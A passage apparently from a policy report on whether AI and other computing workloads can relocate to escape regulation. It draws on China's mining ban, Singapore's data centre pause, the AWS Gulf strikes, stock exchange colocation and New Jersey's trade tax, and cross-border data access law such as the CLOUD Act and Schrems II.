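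*The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* (George, Han and Salvo, 2026) dates China's ban on cryptocurrency mining to May 21, 2021, when a committee of the State Council promised a crackdown. Provincial governments enforced the ban largely through the electricity supply, without needing help from any other country. Yunnan's energy bureau said on June 12 that it would cut off miners' power, and on June 18 Sichuan ordered local power companies to stop supplying them.

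*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network's total hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June. The hashrate then rose by 20 per cent over July and August, and by late December had almost returned to its pre-ban level. Reported mining in China fell to zero in July and August, while other countries' shares rose sharply.

| Share of world hashrate, per cent | April 2021 | April, leaving out China | August 2021 | January 2022 |
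|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 | – | 0 | 21.1 |
| United States | 16.8 | 31.1 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 | 15.2 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Russia | 6.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

When China's miners drop out of the total, every other country's share rises even if no machines move. That effect alone would have raised the US share from 16.8 to 31.1 per cent, which is most of its doubling by August. The doubling therefore does not by itself show that Chinese machines moved to Texas.

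Absolute figures are better evidence that mining moved. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives the US hashrate as 26 exahashes per second in June 2021 (an exahash is a billion billion guesses), 43 in August and 71 in January 2022. But American mining was already growing quickly before the ban, and China's share of the world total had fallen from 75.5 per cent in September 2019 to 46 per cent in April 2021, so some of the later US growth would probably have happened anyway.

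George and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the ban from these trends by comparing mining equipment with similar electronic goods, and mining regions with other regions, before and after May 2021. After the ban, China's exports of mining equipment to other mining countries rose by 30 per cent relative to similar products. The increase went mainly to the United States, where the machines went mostly to states that already had a mining industry, such as Texas and Georgia.

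On average, electricity use fell by about 5 per cent in China's four main mining provinces and rose by 2.4 per cent in five US mining states. The American increase offset only 31 per cent of the Chinese reduction, even though the network's hashrate recovered almost completely. Newer machines make more guesses per unit of electricity, which may explain part of the difference.

American imports of mining machines peaked several months after the ban. George and colleagues take this as a sign that US miners wanted more equipment, not just that Chinese miners were getting rid of theirs. Some of the apparent relocation was therefore new sites opened by companies that had never mined in China.

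### Miners who stayed in China

Cambridge's figures for each country come from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see the internet address of every machine that connects to it, and the address usually indicates a country. Four pools, which together had about 37 per cent of the network's hashrate, gave Cambridge totals by location.

This method can mislead because the miners in those pools may not be typical, and because a miner can use a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay to appear to be somewhere else. The data show substantial mining in Ireland and Germany, where the Cambridge researchers know of no significant mining.

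China's reported hashrate went from zero in August 2021 to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22 per cent of the world total. Nobody could have found or built that many hidden sites in a month. The researchers think it is more likely that many miners never stopped, used foreign relays to hide their location over the summer, and switched to Chinese relays when they felt safer. Miners who use a nearby relay lose fewer races to add the next block.

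China's share of mining probably never fell to zero, and some of the mining that other countries appeared to gain that summer may have been in China. The 38 per cent fall is more reliable because it is measured across the whole network and does not depend on where miners say they are. The trade and electricity data also confirm that a lot of mining moved.

China still had 21.1 per cent of the world's hashrate in January 2022, when the Cambridge country series ends. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025), which uses a different method, put China third in the last quarter of 2025, with 14.1 per cent. That was about 145 exahashes per second, nearly five times the figure for September 2021, although today's machines are faster. Miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data centre boom in some energy-rich provinces, according to LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China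 rebounds, defying 2021 ban*.

Sichuan shows how miners could keep operating despite the ban. George and colleagues found no fall in electricity use there, perhaps because small dams could power miners off the grid and the provincial government was slow to enforce the ban. Leaving China also became less attractive. Kazakhstan, the second most popular destination, had repeated power cuts in late 2021, then raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered operations.

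The mining ban supports the premise that firms move computing when rules cost more than moving, but it is an extreme test because miners who stayed and obeyed the law would have had to give up their whole business. Even so, many broke the law rather than move, which proponents of the escape argument tend to leave out. An AI company asked to file reports or admit inspectors would have much less reason to move or break the law.

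### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because the government was concerned about their water and electricity use. Singapore added 768 megawatts of data centre capacity between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. Existing data centres kept running, so the pause affected only where companies could put new ones.

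Many went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. w.media's *Johor* gives the state's capacity as 10 megawatts at the start of 2021 and more than 1,500 in 2024, but the later figure includes sites under construction or in early planning. The Edge Singapore reported a count of only about 200 megawatts in operation.

Analysts generally credit Singapore's pause for Johor's growth. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, describes the growth as spillover from Singapore. Analysys Mason (2024) writes that the pause "created the conditions" for it, but warns investors to scrutinise announcements of new capacity. Neither source offers a causal test like the one for bitcoin, and the timing casts doubt on the explanation. More than a year after the pause began, Johor still had almost no capacity. EdgeProp dates Malaysia's boom to the end of 2022, when the pause was over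 and demand for AI computing was rising rapidly everywhere.

A rough calculation suggests that the pause explains only part of the growth. If Singapore had kept adding 150 megawatts a year, it would have gained about 450 over three years. That is more than the capacity the Edge reported running in Johor, but less than a third of what companies had announced there. Lower costs and support from Malaysia's government also attracted them. Two tenants accounted for most of the running capacity: the Singaporean internet company Sea Group and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ByteDance may have had another reason to be there, since US export controls limit the AI chips it can buy in China.

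Singapore also kept limiting new data centres after its pause ended, which strengthens the case that its limits matter. It then accepted only about 60 megawatts of new applications a year, according to EdgeProp, and in May 2024 it announced at least 300 megawatts more, according to the law firm Linklaters. In August 2026 it provisionally awarded another 200 megawatts, far less than companies had asked for. The credit rating agency Fitch expects much of the unmet demand to go to Johor, according to Business Today's *Singapore's Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026).

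Johor is an unusually easy place to move to. By the distance formula, a server 30 km away adds less than half a millisecond to each exchange, so a company can serve Singapore from Johor with hardly any loss of speed. Companies' moves there are therefore weak evidence that they would put a data centre 5,000 km from its customers to avoid a rule.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On March 2, 2026, AWS confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* quotes the statement. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Further strikes followed until early April.

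AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, which are separate data centres that can take over from one another. This protection failed in the UAE because the strikes knocked out two of the three zones at once. AWS told customers to move workloads to other regions, restore data from backups held elsewhere, and direct internet traffic away from the two countries. It suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia.

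Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company based in Dubai, moved its computing overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. The news site EnterpriseAM was offline for more than a day, then moved to another region and restored missing data by hand from its own computers, as it describes in *AWS signals its Mideast services aren't coming back online soon*. Companies that already had systems in several regions recovered fastest, according to IDC's *Digital Fortresses in the Desert* (2026). For a customer in Dubai, using a server in Frankfurt adds roughly 70 ms per exchange, which hardly matters for a food order.

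Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank restored its mobile service after a 48-hour outage. Accounts of the strikes often mention the outage, but the bank did not give a cause or say that it had moved any computing (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*).

Customers could not move data that had no copy elsewhere. In September AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones, and the Bahrain region was still offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By then most customers were running in other regions. Closed airspace also kept out replacement machines and the specialists to install them.

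Data rules kept other workloads in place even under bombardment, unless a regulator relaxed them. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, writes that banks, hospitals and government agencies under strict data rules could not legally move abroad and had to wait out the failure. This overstates the constraint on UAE banks, because by March 10 the central bank had given them short-term permission to use foreign data centres, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). No other Gulf state had loosened its rules in this way.

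Plans for new AI data centres in the Gulf changed much less. The developer Pure Data Centre Group paused its investments in the region, but The National (2026) reported that Stargate UAE, a very large AI site in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and others, was still on schedule in June and that the UAE had received its first shipments of Nvidia chips in May. In *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman (2026) argues against calls in Washington to move AI workloads out of the Gulf.

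After the attacks in the Gulf, customers rerouted their workloads within days, while the companies building large sites there mostly carried on. The rerouted workloads were largely banking, shopping and delivery software, which runs on ordinary servers that AWS has in many places. Spare AI chips would have been much harder to find. Companies may respond differently to regulation, since they may expect a law to last longer than a war.

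### How mobile AI is compared with mining

George and colleagues suggest that AI data centres may be less mobile than mining farms. They measured only mining, so comparing the two requires considering what the owner of an AI cluster would face in trying to move it abroad, as the miners did.

The price of AI chips is less of an obstacle to moving them than it seems. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars. According to TechRound, the United States allowed two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for about $1 billion. That is about $29,000 per chip, and freight is a small expense by comparison. Three months out of use takes up 5 per cent of a machine's five-year life, whatever its price. For a one-gigawatt AI site, though, that 5 per cent is worth about $1.4 billion, and the owner would also have to leave the building behind.

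Computing is harder to move in stages when the chips depend on fast links to one another. Each mining machine works alone, so a miner can move one truckload while the rest keep mining. The owner of a training cluster has to rebuild its fast network before training can restart at full speed. Inference is easier to move in stages than training, because each group of chips that holds a copy of the model can work without the others.

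Cooling limits where AI hardware can move. Mining machines usually have their own fans and can run in a warehouse or a shipping container beside a power station. Nvidia's latest AI racks need liquid cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity, so the new building must have the pipes, pumps and power ready. Some mining companies might eventually provide such sites. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a wave of capital moving from bitcoin mining into AI.

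Staffing makes little difference to whether AI computing can move. A large AI site needs more technicians than a mining farm, but a company can hire them at the destination, and the researchers who design the model can work from another continent. Closed airspace made staffing a serious problem in the Gulf, but a new regulation would not normally stop people from travelling.

Customers can tie some AI workloads to a location, but not others. A bitcoin miner earns the same reward in Texas as in Sichuan. AI training resembles mining in that no customers are waiting for it. Inference customers, however, may care about delay or have to keep their data in the country.

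Export licences are probably the greatest difference between moving mining machines and moving AI chips. Chinese miners were able to ship their machines to the United States. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips, so an owner trying to escape one government's rules may need US permission to move them. G42 and Humain got their approvals subject to security and reporting conditions. The United States has since made it easier for some companies in the UAE to buy chips, according to The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*. It could presumably make it harder again.

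All of these obstacles apply to moving machines, but AI work can often move without the machines. A miner earns money only by running its machines, so it has to take them along when it relocates. An AI company can send a model's weights abroad in minutes and run the model on chips that are already there. AI is therefore more mobile than mining, provided that spare chips are available. One of AWS's partners told Haranas in September that people do not realise how scarce inference capacity is.

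The owner of the chips left behind need not lose much either. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, ended mining in September 2022, its miners switched their general-purpose graphics chips to other currencies. George and colleagues estimate that this cancelled about 30 per cent of the energy saving. AI chips are also versatile, so a company that moved its training abroad could use its local chips for inference.

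These three cases show that computing can move within days when it has somewhere to go, and that new data centres go elsewhere when a government refuses them space and power. None of them involves an AI company that moved a workload abroad to escape a rule about AI. Companies may respond differently to a rule that leaves AI legal but makes it more expensive. AWS customers who keep inference inside one geography already give up a discount of about 10 per cent, and a rule that added a few per cent to their costs might not be enough to make them leave.

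## Stock exchange servers, colocation rules and New Jersey's proposed tax

Bitcoin miners could leave China because cheap electricity was almost the only thing they had to be near. The fastest share traders, by contrast, pay to keep their servers in the same building as a stock exchange's matching engine, the computer that pairs orders to buy with orders to sell. This practice, called colocation, seems to make their workload harder to move than any voice assistant or chatbot. In 2020 New Jersey, home to the main data centres of all the US stock exchanges, considered taxing the trades they processed there, and the exchanges threatened to leave.

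### Why traders pay for microseconds

Suppose a share is for sale at $10.00 on two exchanges, and a burst of buying on one pushes the price there to $10.01. For an instant, the other exchange still has shares for sale at $10.00. The trader whose order arrives there first gets them, and a trader who arrives a microsecond (a millionth of a second) later gets nothing. Traders call this latency arbitrage.

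A trader in such a race has to be faster than the others, rather than meet a fixed latency budget. By the distance formula, a server one kilometre from the matching engine needs 15 microseconds to exchange messages with it, while a rival's server 50 metres away needs less than one microsecond. The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, called delays this small "utterly meaningless virtually everywhere else" in *Intercontinental Exchange, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2022).

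Traders also buy fast links between exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) runs its markets from Mahwah, in northern New Jersey, and Nasdaq from Carteret, about 55 km south. Light takes about 275 microseconds to travel that distance through a straight glass fibre, but about 183 through air. Some firms therefore send signals through the air along a chain of towers, which saves at least 90 microseconds each way.

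The prices of these links give a rough idea of what the time saved is worth to the firms that buy them. *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC, NYSE American LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2020) lists fees for a wireless link between Mahwah and Carteret, from $10,000 a month for 10 megabits per second, which is slower than many home connections, to $45,000 a month for 200. The 200-megabit link costs $540,000 a year, and a firm that buys it presumably expects to earn more than that from it. Much of the gain in a race to trade first comes from slower investors, so the benefit to the public could be far smaller than the value to the buyer, or even negative.

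### Equal cables in the European Union

Traders care only about their speed relative to each other, so an exchange can treat them fairly by giving them all the same delay. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/573* (2017), which has applied since January 2018, requires trading venues to give all subscribers to the same colocation service the same conditions, including space, power, cooling and cable length. If one customer's rack is 20 metres from the matching engine and another's is 80 metres away, the exchange can run 80 metres of cable to both and coil up the spare. Venues must also monitor delays, publish their prices and explain how they allocate space.

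The exchange can still refuse to expand when its racks are full, and it can decide which types of trader to admit as long as its criteria are objective. It can also sell several grades of speed, because it only has to treat customers equally if they have the same type of access. A firm that cannot afford the fastest grade is therefore still at a disadvantage.

The regulation covers data centres that the venue owns, data centres that another company owns and runs for the venue under an outsourcing arrangement, and nearby hosting by firms that have a contract with the venue. An exchange therefore can't avoid the rule by renting space in another company's building. The duty falls on the exchange, wherever in the EU its machines are.

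### The pole at Mahwah

US exchanges must file their rules, including their fees, with the SEC for approval. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), NYSE's parent company, sold its wireless links at Mahwah through a group of sister companies and argued that they were not part of the exchange. SEC staff disagreed, so NYSE and its four sister exchanges filed the fees in January 2020 but maintained that they did not have to.

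Competitors objected to ICE's companies having exclusive use of a pole on the grounds of the data centre, 700 feet (213 metres) closer to the traders' servers than the nearest pole open to other firms. ICE's signals could cover that distance through air instead of glass fibre, which takes 0.7 microseconds instead of 1.1. The D.C. Circuit called this saving of about a third of a microsecond an "insuperable latency advantage".

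The exchanges agreed to cancel the advantage with extra cable. Under the rule the SEC approved in October 2020, the fibre from the private pole into the building must be at least as long as the fibre from the nearest commercial pole. It must be longer still if the private pole is also closer to the data centre at the other end. Inside the building, the fibre from the entry panel to the cabinet must be the same length for every customer.

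ICE still challenged the SEC's authority over the links in court, and lost in January 2022. The law that created the SEC's powers defines a "facility" of an exchange to include property "whether on the premises or not", and communication systems that run to or from the exchange with its consent. ICE warned that this reading would let the SEC regulate every telephone company and courier involved in a trade. The court replied that traders bought these links only for trading and that they could not exist without the exchange's consent. It also refused to treat the sister companies as outsiders, because an exchange could then escape supervision by reorganising itself.

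SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce had doubted that belonging to the same corporate group was enough to make a company part of the exchange. The court didn't settle how far the definition extends to companies outside the group, so an independent firm with its own towers may well be free of these rules.

One of the links runs to Markham, Ontario. The SEC approved the fees for that link too, and did not need Canada's help because it was supervising exchanges registered in the United States.

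A regulator can also make speed less valuable. In a separate ruling in July 2022, the same court upheld the SEC's approval of one exchange's attempt to stop investors from trading on price changes before others could know about them (D.C. Circuit 2022).

### India's colocation case

India's largest colocation dispute concerned favouritism inside the National Stock Exchange's (NSE) own data centre. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), alleged that NSE had given certain brokers better connections to the servers that sent out its prices. In 2019, SEBI ordered NSE to give up 6.25 billion rupees, plus interest at 12 per cent a year from April 2014 (Khan, 2026, *SC allows NSE and SEBI to settle co-location dispute*).

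The exchange appealed, and in January 2023 a tribunal cancelled that order and instead made NSE pay about 1 billion rupees for failures of due diligence. The tribunal upheld the non-monetary penalties, according to Rediff's *Sebi agrees in principle to NSE colo-dark fibre settlement* (2026). SEBI then took the case to the Supreme Court.

NSE offered to settle in June 2025 and raised its offer in March 2026 to 14.9 billion rupees. About 12.2 billion of this was for the colocation case, according to Outlook Business, and the rest was for a related case about brokers' private fibre lines. NSE paid on July 31, 2026, and the Supreme Court closed SEBI's appeals on September 3, as the National Stock Exchange of India (2026) told investors.

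By then SEBI had already lost once in the dispute over money, but it had stronger leverage because NSE had wanted to sell its shares to the public since 2016 and SEBI would not approve the sale while the case was open. The sale took place in September 2026, about two weeks after the appeals ended. SEBI could have delayed it even if NSE's servers had been in Singapore.

### New Jersey's tax on trades

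New Jersey had no such power over the exchanges. In July 2020, with the pandemic draining the state's budget, Assemblyman John McKeon introduced a bill to tax trades that passed through machines in the state. The New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 4402* (2020) proposed a tax of $0.0025 on each financial transaction "processed through electronic infrastructure located in this State", wherever the buyer and seller were. The tax would apply to anyone who processed at least 10,000 transactions a year, but only the first processor of each transaction would have to pay.

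The amount owed under the quarter-cent tax depended on what counted as a transaction. Walczak, in *New York Stock Exchange Signals Willingness to Relocate Servers*, read the bill as taxing each share, so a purchase of 1,000 shares would incur $2.50 in tax. McKeon expected the tax to raise about $10 billion a year, according to The Bond Buyer. That would take four trillion taxable transactions a year, which suggests that he was counting shares too. His estimate also assumes that the trading would stay in New Jersey.

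In a notice on September 11, NYSE (2020) told its members that it could switch its markets to another data centre "in a matter of minutes". It also said it would run one of those markets, NYSE Chicago, from its second site, on East Cermak Road in Chicago, from September 28 to October 2. On Saturday, September 26, the exchanges held a simulated trading day from their backup sites. In its notice of the test, NYSE gave disaster recovery and "adverse tax policies" as the reasons for it.

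State leaders retreated before either event took place. On September 16, five days after the *Wall Street Journal* reported the threat, they left the tax out of their budget deal, according to *N.J. won't push for tax on stock trades* (Wildstein, 2020). The threat was probably not the only reason. Governor Phil Murphy liked the tax but had never counted on its revenue, partly because he expected lawsuits, and the deal raised money from a tax on millionaires instead. On September 17 he said that he and the legislators were still working on the idea, according to ASPPA, an association of pension professionals.

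In October, McKeon cut the proposed rate by 96 per cent, to a hundredth of a cent, and limited the tax to two years. New Jersey 101.5, a local radio station, reported that he made both changes in response to the industry's objections. InvestmentNews' *NYSE threatens to move out of New Jersey if trade tax is imposed* (2020) reported that the state now expected the tax to raise $500 million a year. At a committee hearing on October 19, which ended without a vote, an executive of NYSE's parent company told legislators that being close to New York City was "no longer relevant in today's trading environment".

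Nasdaq made its own demonstration a week later. From October 26 to 30, it ran PSX, the share market of its Philadelphia exchange, from Chicago, then moved it back to Carteret on November 2, according to NJBIA, a New Jersey business association. The exchange said in a filing, published by the SEC as *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Nasdaq PHLX LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2020), that it wanted to show that it was "capable of and willing to operate outside of the State of New Jersey".

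Texas courted the exchanges, and Connecticut passed a law offering data centres long tax breaks, with a commitment not to tax transactions. Egea, in *N.J. now in lose-lose position with stock exchanges*, quotes Connecticut's economic commissioner as saying "if you tax someone who can leave, they leave." Egea runs a group that campaigned against the tax, but she estimates only a modest immediate loss to the two host towns. Mahwah would have lost nearly $2 million a year in property tax and Carteret about $650,000.

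McKeon's bill never left committee and died in January 2022, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A4402* (2020). Legislators have introduced a version of it in every session since. BillTrack50's *NJ A1757* (2022) shows that one died in January 2024, and its *NJ S1116* (2024) shows that another died on January 12, 2026. The next day McKeon, by then a state senator, introduced the tax again at the original rate, and the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ S2284* (2026).

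### What the one-week trials left out

A week in Chicago does not prove that a permanent move would have been cheap. McCrank (2020), in *U.S. market could benefit if exchanges exit New Jersey in tax spat*, reported that both companies picked their smallest exchange for the trial. The rest of NYSE's markets stayed in Mahwah. NYSE also let traders reach the Chicago site over its network from their existing servers in Mahwah, so they avoided relocating those servers, which would have been their largest expense in a permanent move.

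Nasdaq also expected that some members might trade differently that week. In a filing with the SEC, it changed how it calculated their volume discounts for October so that no member would lose a discount because of the move. This suggests that Nasdaq thought the location could make some difference.

The trials also relied on the exchanges' backup sites, and an exchange that moved to its backup permanently would need to find a new one. An internal NYSE memo obtained by The Bond Buyer said that preparing for the tax would include finding new data centre locations to replace the New Jersey site and keep backups in different regions. In the report's terms, each trial was a rerouting to an existing site, whereas a real departure would have required the exchanges to do new siting and the traders to move hardware.

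Moving to Chicago might not have let the exchanges avoid a transaction tax. Accounting Today's *Leaving N.J. for Chicago gives no easy tax fix to Nasdaq, NYSE* noted that one was being discussed there too, though there was no formal proposal at the time. Exchanges had already responded to one such idea, the "LaSalle Street Tax", by pointing out how easily they could move, according to Loyola University Chicago's *The Problem With Financial Transaction Taxes*.

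Some traders would have lost a lot if all 16 exchanges had moved to their backup sites. Those sites were in the same Chicago building, while the main sites were in three data centres spread over 50 miles of New Jersey, so the move would have left little distance between exchanges for traders to race across. One head of trading told McCrank that many investments in fast infrastructure would become obsolete. He saw this as a benefit because slower investors would lose less to latency arbitrage, but the owners of the wireless towers would presumably have seen it as a loss.

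Whether the exchanges would have left depends on the tax rate. At $10 billion a year, avoiding the tax would have covered the cost of almost any move within months. The October version would have raised $1 billion in total and then expired, so an exchange might reasonably have passed the cost on to its customers and waited for the tax to end. Even Walczak, who opposed the tax and thought the threat to leave was credible, conceded that relocation had costs.

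In June 2022 Euronext, which runs the Paris and Amsterdam exchanges among others, moved its main trading data centre from Basildon in England to Bergamo in Italy, more than a year after announcing the plan. The move shows that an exchange can take its colocation customers to another country if it gives them time to prepare. Euronext had motives other than tax, including Brexit and its purchase of the Milan exchange.

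### Being near a machine and being in a territory

Traders who compete on speed need to be near the exchange, wherever it is. If NYSE moved its matching engine from Mahwah to Chicago, about 1,130 km away, a trader who stayed in Mahwah would need about 17 milliseconds (17,000 microseconds) to send a message and get a reply. Every fast trader would have to follow, since a difference of a third of a microsecond has already led to a lawsuit.

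A single trader can hardly move alone, but the whole cluster would leave if one company, the exchange, decided to go. Each firm in Mahwah would truthfully tell a tax official that it could not work from Chicago, and the official could wrongly conclude that the cluster cannot leave.

The SEC would have lost very little authority through such a move. When Nasdaq ran PSX from Chicago for a week, it still had to file its adjustment to the discounts with the SEC. The SEC's authority comes from the exchange's registration, which is valid in every US state and which the SEC can suspend or withdraw wherever the servers are.

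New Jersey had jurisdiction only because the machines were in the state, and the exchange could move them. The SEC also had jurisdiction over the operator and could stop the exchange from doing business in the United States. This example compares a state government with a federal agency in the same country, so it is weaker evidence about moves across a national border. If NYSE moved its machines to Toronto, the SEC could no longer send inspectors into the building without Canadian consent. It could still threaten NYSE's registration, and that threat would matter far more than inspections to an exchange whose business is trading American shares.

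This arrangement has also existed across a national border in Europe. While Euronext's machines were in Basildon, French authorities supervised a Paris exchange whose trades took place in England. The exchange still needed its French authorisation, even after Brexit put those machines outside the EU.

### AI workloads with a hub

The matching engine is a hub, a machine that other workloads must be close to. Some AI workloads also have a hub, and where they can run depends on whether it can be moved.

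| Workload | What it must be near | Can it go abroad? |
|---|---|---|
| Trading model that acts in microseconds | The matching engine | Only with the exchange |
| Agent that makes thousands of database queries in sequence | The database, or a copy | Yes, if the data may leave |
| Tightly linked training | The other chips in the cluster | Yes, as a whole cluster |
| Fast control of a factory robot | The robot | Only with the factory |
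| Chat and document sorting | Nothing in particular | Yes |

Few AI models used in trading belong in the first row. A model that acts within microseconds has to be very small, or its computing time would add more delay than the cable. A large language model that reads company announcements and takes a second to begin its answer gains nothing useful from saving 90 microseconds. It could run in another country and send its output to a simple program beside the exchange. Colocation therefore ties only the last, fast step of a trading system to the exchange's location. Most of the AI computing behind that step, including training, can move as easily as any other AI computing.

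An agent that depends on a database is less tied to one location than a trader is, because the owner of a database can copy it. Nobody can usefully copy a matching engine, since a single machine must determine which order came first. An agent that only reads hospital records could work from a copy on another continent. If it also changes the records, the copies must be kept consistent, which brings back some of the delay. The strongest constraint on the agent's location is usually legal, since a localisation law can forbid moving the copy out of the country.

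Like the traders' servers in Mahwah, the chips in a training cluster have to stay together, but there is usually no licensed institution, such as the exchange, at the centre. So a government that wants to supervise training cannot copy the SEC's method unless it first creates a licence that the developer needs.

Banks, exchanges and hospitals are already licensed. The Mahwah ruling let the SEC regulate a wireless link because the link served an exchange that the SEC supervised. A bank regulator could reason similarly about an AI agent that moves customers' money, and hold the bank responsible for the agent wherever it runs. The bank would need to show the regulator what the agent did, which could be difficult if a foreign company operates the agent and keeps the logs.

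## Foreign cloud providers, data residency and the courts

The AI agent logs that a regulator wants may be on a server in its own capital but controlled by a foreign company. This is common, since US companies run 48 per cent, by value, of the data centre projects that Richardson and colleagues counted outside the United States. The best-known dispute over what such control means concerned one Microsoft customer's emails.

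### Emails on a server in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in Dublin. Microsoft stored emails near the country a customer named when signing up, and it did not verify that country. An employee in the United States could have retrieved the emails with internal software, without help from anyone in Ireland.

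Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant has no force in Ireland. The government replied that it was not sending officers to Dublin, only ordering a US company to produce something the company controlled. Two lower courts agreed with the government, but in July 2016 a federal appeals court sided with Microsoft. It reasoned that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the law behind the warrant, protects the privacy of emails, that the intrusion would take place where Microsoft seized them, in Ireland, and that Congress had not extended the law abroad. Judge Gerard Lynch accepted the result but was uneasy that a US resident could now put emails out of a US warrant's reach by telling Microsoft that he lived in Ireland.

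Ireland told the US Supreme Court that it would consider a request under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. The US investigation would then have depended on Irish help, which the strict test of regulatory power excludes.

Congress ended the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The CLOUD Act, which became law in March 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

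Under the CLOUD Act, US investigators still need a judge's warrant to read someone's emails, even when the emails are stored abroad. The act can also apply to foreign companies that do enough business in the United States for its courts to have authority over them. It allows the United States to make agreements with other countries that let each country's investigators send orders directly to the other's providers. The United Kingdom has had one since 2022 and Australia since 2024, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019.

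Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, a foreign court's order to transfer personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. A US company with European customers may therefore have to choose between disobeying a US judge and risking a European fine.

### The Schrems II ruling

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement that thousands of companies relied on for such transfers. It found that US surveillance law allowed more collection than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to challenge it in court. Companies could still use standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission,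 but they had to check whether the law at the destination would let the recipient comply with them.

The ruling, known as Schrems II, could be enforced because Facebook's parent company, Meta, has a subsidiary and a great deal of revenue in the EU. In May 2023 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €1.2 billion over its data transfers and ordered it to suspend them. The European Commission approved a replacement for Privacy Shield two months later, and the EU's General Court upheld the replacement in September 2025.

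Schrems II gave companies a reason to keep European data in European data centres. This protects the data less if a US company runs the data centre, because Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the surveillance law that troubled the court, works through orders to US providers. Those orders can probably cover data that a provider holds in Frankfurt.

### Testimony in Paris and an order from Ontario

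On June 10, 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' consent. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. Microsoft's critics tend to leave out this second point, which suggests that the risk has so far been small for French public data. But a government planning for a serious dispute with Washington would care more about what US law permits.

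Location settings for AI inference do not remove this risk either. But a provider that keeps no copy of the prompt has much less to hand over, so for a chatbot, logging rules may matter more than the choice of region.

In April 2024 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police used a similar power to obtain an order for account data linked to four internet addresses at OVHcloud, a French company and one of Europe's largest cloud providers. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. A 1968 French law forbids companies from giving certain business information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels, and French officials warned OVHcloud that complying would break it. In September 2025 an Ontario judge still upheld the order, partly because OVHcloud does business in Canada over the internet. The company asked a higher court to review the decision.

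OVHcloud would have broken either French or Canadian law. A company in that position has reason to obey whichever state can hurt it more. That state is the United States for Microsoft and presumably France for OVHcloud, which has its headquarters there, though Canada could also act against OVHcloud's data centres in Quebec.

The EU has since given its own investigators this kind of power. Since August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has allowed them to order any provider that offers services in the EU to produce data, wherever the provider stores it. The normal deadline is ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. According to Tech Policy Press, China's National Intelligence Law obliges Chinese firms to cooperate with state intelligence work both at home and abroad. Malaysia hosts data centres of both AWS and the Chinese company Alibaba, so the United States and China might each reach machines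 on Malaysian soil through the companies that own them. Hosting both also gives Malaysia a second supplier if one cuts it off.

### Orders to cut off service

An order to hand over data leaves the service running, and the customer may never hear of it. If the provider is instead ordered to cut off service, the data may stay where it is, but the customer can't use it. The provider can usually cut off service from its headquarters by disabling accounts.

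Nayara Energy, which runs one of India's largest oil refineries, lost its Microsoft services on July 22, 2025. Four days earlier the EU had imposed sanctions on Nayara because the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. Staff could not open their email or use Teams, and Nayara said it had lost access to its own data even though it had paid for its licences. It sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, before the court had ruled, and said it was discussing the matter with the EU.

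So a European rule, applied by a US company, disrupted an Indian refinery. India had some power over Microsoft, because the company has a large business there and an Indian court could have ordered it to reconnect Nayara. But India could act only after the service had stopped, and the refinery went a week without email.

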